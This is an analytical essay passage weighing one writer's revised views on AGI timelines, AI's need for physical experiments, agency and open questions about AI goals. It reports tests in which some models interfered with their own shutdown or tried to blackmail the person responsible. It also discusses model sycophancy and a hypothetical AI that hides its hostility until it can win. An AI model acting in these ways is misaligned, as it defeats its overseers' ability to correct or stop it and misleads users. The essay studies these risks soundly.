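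The widest disagreement is in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation from late November. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as the median date for full automation, seven years after Constantin's mark. If full automation includes physical work, this is a much higher standard than Alexander's. Erdil also sees a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself fast enough to make many years of progress in months on a fixed supply of chips. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50%. Christiano is closer to Kokotajlo, and in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* he gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

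Of these forecasters, Erdil is closest to Constantin's 2023 position, and thinks it is too early for a pause. But Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that even the lower probability is high enough that the world needs a serious plan.

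## What Constantin took back in 2024 and what they kept

Constantin gave up much of their 2023 position thirteen months after publishing it. In *Rethinking AI*, they withdrew the essay's view of the AI industry, kept some of its doubts about the technology, and admitted that they didn't know what to expect from AGI. They added that they still weren't worried on an emotional level, and that they mostly sympathised more with AI developers than with activists calling for regulation.

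### A less timid industry

Constantin's clearest mistake was expecting nobody to spend serious money on robots that learn, and they later felt "a little silly" about it. By May 2024, they noted, the robot maker Figure AI had raised $675 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Skild had reportedly raised close to $300 million for a robotics foundation model, a large network meant to serve as the basis for many different robots. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li was starting a company to work on spatial reasoning.

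Funding is the right evidence here because the claim was about whether anyone would pay, but it doesn't show that the robots will work or sell. Constantin's reasons for doubt, such as the expense of training robots in the real world, could all have been sound, with investors deciding that the problems were worth paying to overcome.

Constantin had also thought that serious engineers and people who dreamed of AGI were separate groups. They had sympathised with the AI researcher François Chollet, who, in their summary, held that nobody who worked on the models entertained "Rapture-of-the-Nerds fantasies". But by 2024, Constantin wrote, Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had cofounded an AGI company. Constantin probably meant Keen Technologies, which the programmer John Carmack founded in 2022 and Sutton joined a year later. Constantin also mentioned OpenAI's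 chief executive leading employees in chants of "Feel the AGI". According to press accounts, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the chants. This supports Constantin's point more strongly, because Sutskever had helped to invent the methods behind the models.

Constantin traced all these mistakes to having ignored selection when they formed their low opinion of institutions. Most people in a field can be as narrow-minded as Constantin had supposed, but if there is a huge reward for building the most powerful technology, the money will go to those who aren't.

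Constantin had been judging the field by its typical member, and a made-up example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a hundred groups could pursue an unfashionable idea, and each has an independent 2% chance of doing it competently. A typical group will almost certainly fail, but there is an 87% chance that at least one will succeed.

Constantin allowed one exception, that governments could still stop a lucrative technology by force. Selection also can't make an impossible idea work. Constantin concluded that anyone with a halfway credible plan for a better kind of AI would get an adequate chance to test it, though the test might fail.

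Constantin's example of a successful ambitious bet was Tesla's attempt to build self-driving cars that rely on cameras alone. Most rivals also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. People drive by sight, so cameras should be enough in principle, but the software has to be much better. Constantin thought Tesla had the most advanced system on the market, though they admitted that they no longer followed the industry closely. Tesla was a doubtful choice, because in 2024 its system still needed a human driver to supervise it, while Waymo's taxis, which use lidar, already carried passengers with nobody at the wheel. The example does show that a company will fund the harder approach, which is what Constantin had denied.

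These admissions undermine the essay's forecast. Constantin could no longer assume that nearly all the money would go into larger models and small improvements, or that the few people trying something else would struggle alone for years. Their proposal to talk the AI dreamers out of publishing also looked much less promising, because Constantin had since met people who seemed competent and insightful and who supported building a superintelligence.

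It is less clear how far Constantin changed their mind about the models themselves. They wrote that they no longer held the essay's doubt about the "special sauce", but nearly all the evidence they gave was about people and money. They still rejected the idea that humans are basically big language models, and complained of an anti-intellectual urge to "round down" what human minds do to something more routine. The most consistent reading is that Constantin now expected somebody to find whatever the models lacked, but did not expect that making the models larger would be enough. They thought the industry would create full minds "sooner-or-later" and gave no new date, so a long wait remained possible.

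### What AI can learn without experiments

Constantin still believed that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. They thought a language model trained only on digital data that its developers had bought or found in public would not, for instance, invent molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines built with atomic precision. This example matters to the case for doom because Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins, and so obtains a tiny factory that can build deadlier things. People do the physical work in this scenario, but the AI's design has to work with little or no trial and error. Constantin doubted that papers, manuals and diagrams contain enough information for that.

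The state of the scientific literature supports them. Asimov Press' *AI for Science* describes biology papers as scattered with misleading results, some made up and others caused by poor statistics. Scientists publish their successes and leave out most of the rest, so many waste time on experiments that others have already tried. A clever enough reader could perhaps spot many of the errors by comparing papers, but couldn't recover the results of failed experiments that nobody wrote down.

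AI's recent successes in mathematics don't count against Constantin here. In *Import AI 480*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence turned a conjecture about quantum computing into a theorem, and observes that it is becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge. A proof follows from definitions, so an AI can find and check one without physical experiments. An AI could not determine whether a molecule was poisonous this way unless the relevant facts were already in its data or followed from laws it had enough computing power to apply.

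Constantin was also willing to bet that no version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, would replace in vitro experiments, which test molecules or cells outside a living body. Their testable prediction was that every drug entering clinical trials would have been tested in vitro before it was tested on animals.

Rentosertib, developed for a disease that scars the lungs, is the drug that enthusiasts most often cite as AI's own work, which makes it a natural case to check. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The prediction held, because the company's chemists still made dozens of candidates and tested them on the protein and on cells before moving to animals and then to patients.

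However, the prediction would probably hold even if Constantin were wrong about what AI can do. In vitro tests are cheap compared with animal studies, and regulators expect some of them before a drug reaches people. A company whose AI designed a good drug at the first attempt every time would still have reason to run them. A better test of Constantin's larger claim would be how many molecules chemists have to make before one works. If that number fell from dozens to one across many diseases, laboratory testing would have become a formality, and the claim would be in doubt even though their prediction still held.

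AI can also run experiments instead of doing without them. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that AI-enabled robots at the A-Lab in Berkeley work through the night making new materials, and each result helps determine the next experiment. If a rack jams or a sample spills, work stops and an alert goes to a sleeping graduate student, who tries to fix the problem from bed using the lab's cameras. The lab has also needed human judgement. After it announced a large batch of new compounds in 2023, outside chemists argued that its software had misidentified many of them.

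Constantin's claim is compatible with all this, since the A-Lab learns by interacting with the world. But the claim is much less comforting if an AI can do the interacting itself, because it then limits only how fast the AI can master the physical world, not how far it can get. Suppose developing a material takes twenty week-long rounds of experiments. An AI that chose its experiments better might need only five, and robots could run many experiments in each round. On Constantin's view, the AI would always need at least one round. People might have months or years to notice what such an AI was making, but that time would help only if they were watching and could stop it.

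A reader of *Rethinking AI* gave a different kind of example, the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that an AI flew in mock dogfights against human pilots. A person sat on board, ready to take over. Engineers understand flight well enough to build good simulators, so an AI can do much of its practice in them before it flies. Simulation helps less with a task like handling tangled cables, or with a disease whose causes nobody knows. So the amount of real-world experiment an AI needs depends on how much people have already learned about the subject and put into a form the AI can use.

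### Agency and self-protection

Constantin also kept the view that there is something special about agency. They admitted they didn't fully understand it, but thought humans and other mammals clearly have it. It might include awareness of one's own existence, which an AI would need before it could robustly protect itself or gather resources. Constantin didn't think any 2024 model had this.

If self-awareness means having experiences, it is hard to see why self-protection should require it. A phone that dims its screen when the battery runs low protects itself in a very simple way. The word "robustly" excludes the phone, which can only respond to threats its designers foresaw. To deal with unforeseen threats, a machine would need to know that it is a program running on particular computers and that its plans will fail if someone turns those computers off. A machine might have this factual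 knowledge whether or not it feels anything.

AI researchers call knowledge of this kind situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise what it is and whether someone is testing it. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, reported that signs of it had jumped in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. Whether or not AI is truly self-aware, Clark is frightened because he takes the signs as a symptom of something very complicated inside the system that nobody can fully explain or predict. His evidence weakens Constantin's claim if by awareness they meant knowledge, but has little bearing on it if they meant experience.

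Researchers have also tested whether models act to preserve themselves. Typically, a model working on a task in a simulated office or computer system finds evidence that someone is about to shut it down or replace it. Some models have interfered with the shutdown or tried to blackmail the person responsible, while others have complied. Changing the instructions has changed the results a lot.

A model may resist shutdown because it was trained to finish tasks and being shut down would prevent that. It may also be imitating fiction, since its training data contain many stories about machines that do the same. The first explanation is close to Yudkowsky's argument from instrumental convergence. The second would matter less if the behaviour disappeared in situations that didn't resemble a story, although resistance in the situations that did would still be a problem.

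These tests show that self-protective behaviour can appear in models without anyone intending it, but not the robust kind Constantin meant, which would have to persist across many ordinary situations and changes in wording. Situational awareness also makes the tests harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or play along with a scenario it knows is fake.

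Even if Constantin was right that AI lacked agency in 2024, it doesn't follow that people should relax. The reader who mentioned the F-16 compared language models to the part of a person's mind that can hold a conversation while half asleep. In that state, this reader could answer simple questions but couldn't do any maths, and remembered nothing afterwards. They thought that developers had built a superhuman version of this part, much as they had built a superhuman visual system, and that a breakthrough in agency would lead to superhuman AGI in less than five years. Language models now do mathematics extremely well, so that part of the comparison is out of date. But it still raises a real difficulty for Constantin, because the more abilities AI acquires without agency, the more capable it will be when someone adds agency.

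### The questions left open

By 2024, Constantin could no longer put off the question of what AGI would do. They thought anyone trying to answer it in advance would have to reason a priori, from general principles instead of observation, because there is no AGI to observe yet.

Constantin didn't think reasoning from general principles was useless. Pure mathematics depends on it, and it would be self-contradictory to use such reasoning to argue that it is worthless. But they trusted it less than reasoning based on plenty of evidence, and warned that people may not have enough information to do more than guess, even about whether everyone is going to die. They listed three things they wanted to think about.

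The first was how likely it is that a nonhuman mind would have goals incompatible with human life. The orthogonality thesis can't settle this, because it covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. Twenty words drawn at random from a dictionary would almost certainly be gibberish, yet most sentences people write make sense. In the same way, most possible minds might be hostile to us while most of the minds developers build are not, depending on how developers arrive at them.

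The kind of AI that companies choose to build matters too. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses Eric Drexler's model of Comprehensive AI Services, in which advanced AI need not be agentic or seek power by default. One service might translate documents and another design circuits, without either having goals for the world as a whole. The essay adds that there may still be pressure towards agents. Companies have felt it, because an AI that can complete a whole project is worth more to them than one that needs instructions at every step.

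Constantin also counted a broad range of outcomes as good, including "posthuman" life if we would think it as worthy a successor as our own distant descendants, whose culture would be alien to us anyway. They pointed out that a modern Westerner can more easily sympathise with an android from *Star Trek* than with Genghis Khan. Someone who cares mainly that the people now alive survive will set a stricter standard, and so will count more possible minds as dangerous.

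Constantin next considered what some writers call a wrapper-mind, an AI that uses its intelligence only to maximize a fixed utility function, which is a rule that scores every possible outcome. Constantin wondered whether such a rigid goal would make the mind ineffective in the real world. It might end up like the machine that could only balance the four bodily fluids. If so, the difficulty of keeping a goal through a change of concepts could offer some protection against the most single-minded kind of AI. But a machine might translate its goal into new concepts and remain just as single-minded, and a rigid machine might do great damage before its concepts made it ineffective.

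In *faul_sname's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, one contributor doubted that advanced agents must pursue their goals without limit. The alternative was a homeostatic agent, which tries to keep certain things in balance, as a thermostat does with temperature. Another contributor argued that if such an agent would act to make future imbalance less likely, it is really an unlimited maximiser. A machine that had to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees for ever could always reduce the risk of failure a little more, first with a spare generator and eventually by controlling the power grid. If the agent would not act this way, the contributor argued, it probably isn't powerful, because powerful agents are those that can steer distant parts of the world towards a chosen state.

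This leaves out many intermediate cases. A gardener prepares the greenhouse for next winter, not for the next thousand years, and stops when the remaining risk is small. An AI could have similar limits on how far ahead it looks and how much certainty it wants. It is unclear whether developers can reliably give it those limits, and an agent that plans only a year ahead could still do a lot of harm.

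Finally, Constantin asked what people select for when they train AI systems and choose which to buy. Natural selection shaped human brains, while AI has to survive in an environment of developers, customers and the wider society. Perhaps that environment favours safe and friendly AI by default, since few people will keep paying for a product that harms them.

But customers can reject only the harm they notice, and only after it has happened. If a hostile AI behaved well until it could win, as Yudkowsky fears, customers would keep choosing it until then. Buyers also have little reason to avoid a product that harms other people. And they may like things that are bad for them, as Constantin (2025) seems to recognise in a later post, *Tech for Thinking*. There, Constantin worried about a "big push" towards sloppy, lowest-common-denominator uses of language models. They mentioned widespread cheating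 in schools, declining literacy and attention spans, and the models' tendency to flatter users (sycophancy), which can distort people's view of the world. People choose a flattering model, and it is friendly in a sense, but not in the way that would make a superintelligence safe. Constantin still thought there was time to build something better, and suggested workshops for people who wanted to try.

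The question about selection depends less on a priori reasoning than the other two, because people can already observe which models succeed and how those models behave. But they can't observe whether the same pressures would work on an AI much more capable than its customers.

All three questions concern what goals an AI would have or whether it could pursue them effectively. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental problem is instead the power that superintelligence will confer, along with the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. He thinks many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. An AI that did exactly what its user asked would be a success by the market's standards, but it would also help a user who asked for a weapon. The need for physical experiments would then be less of an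 obstacle, because the user could provide the laboratory.
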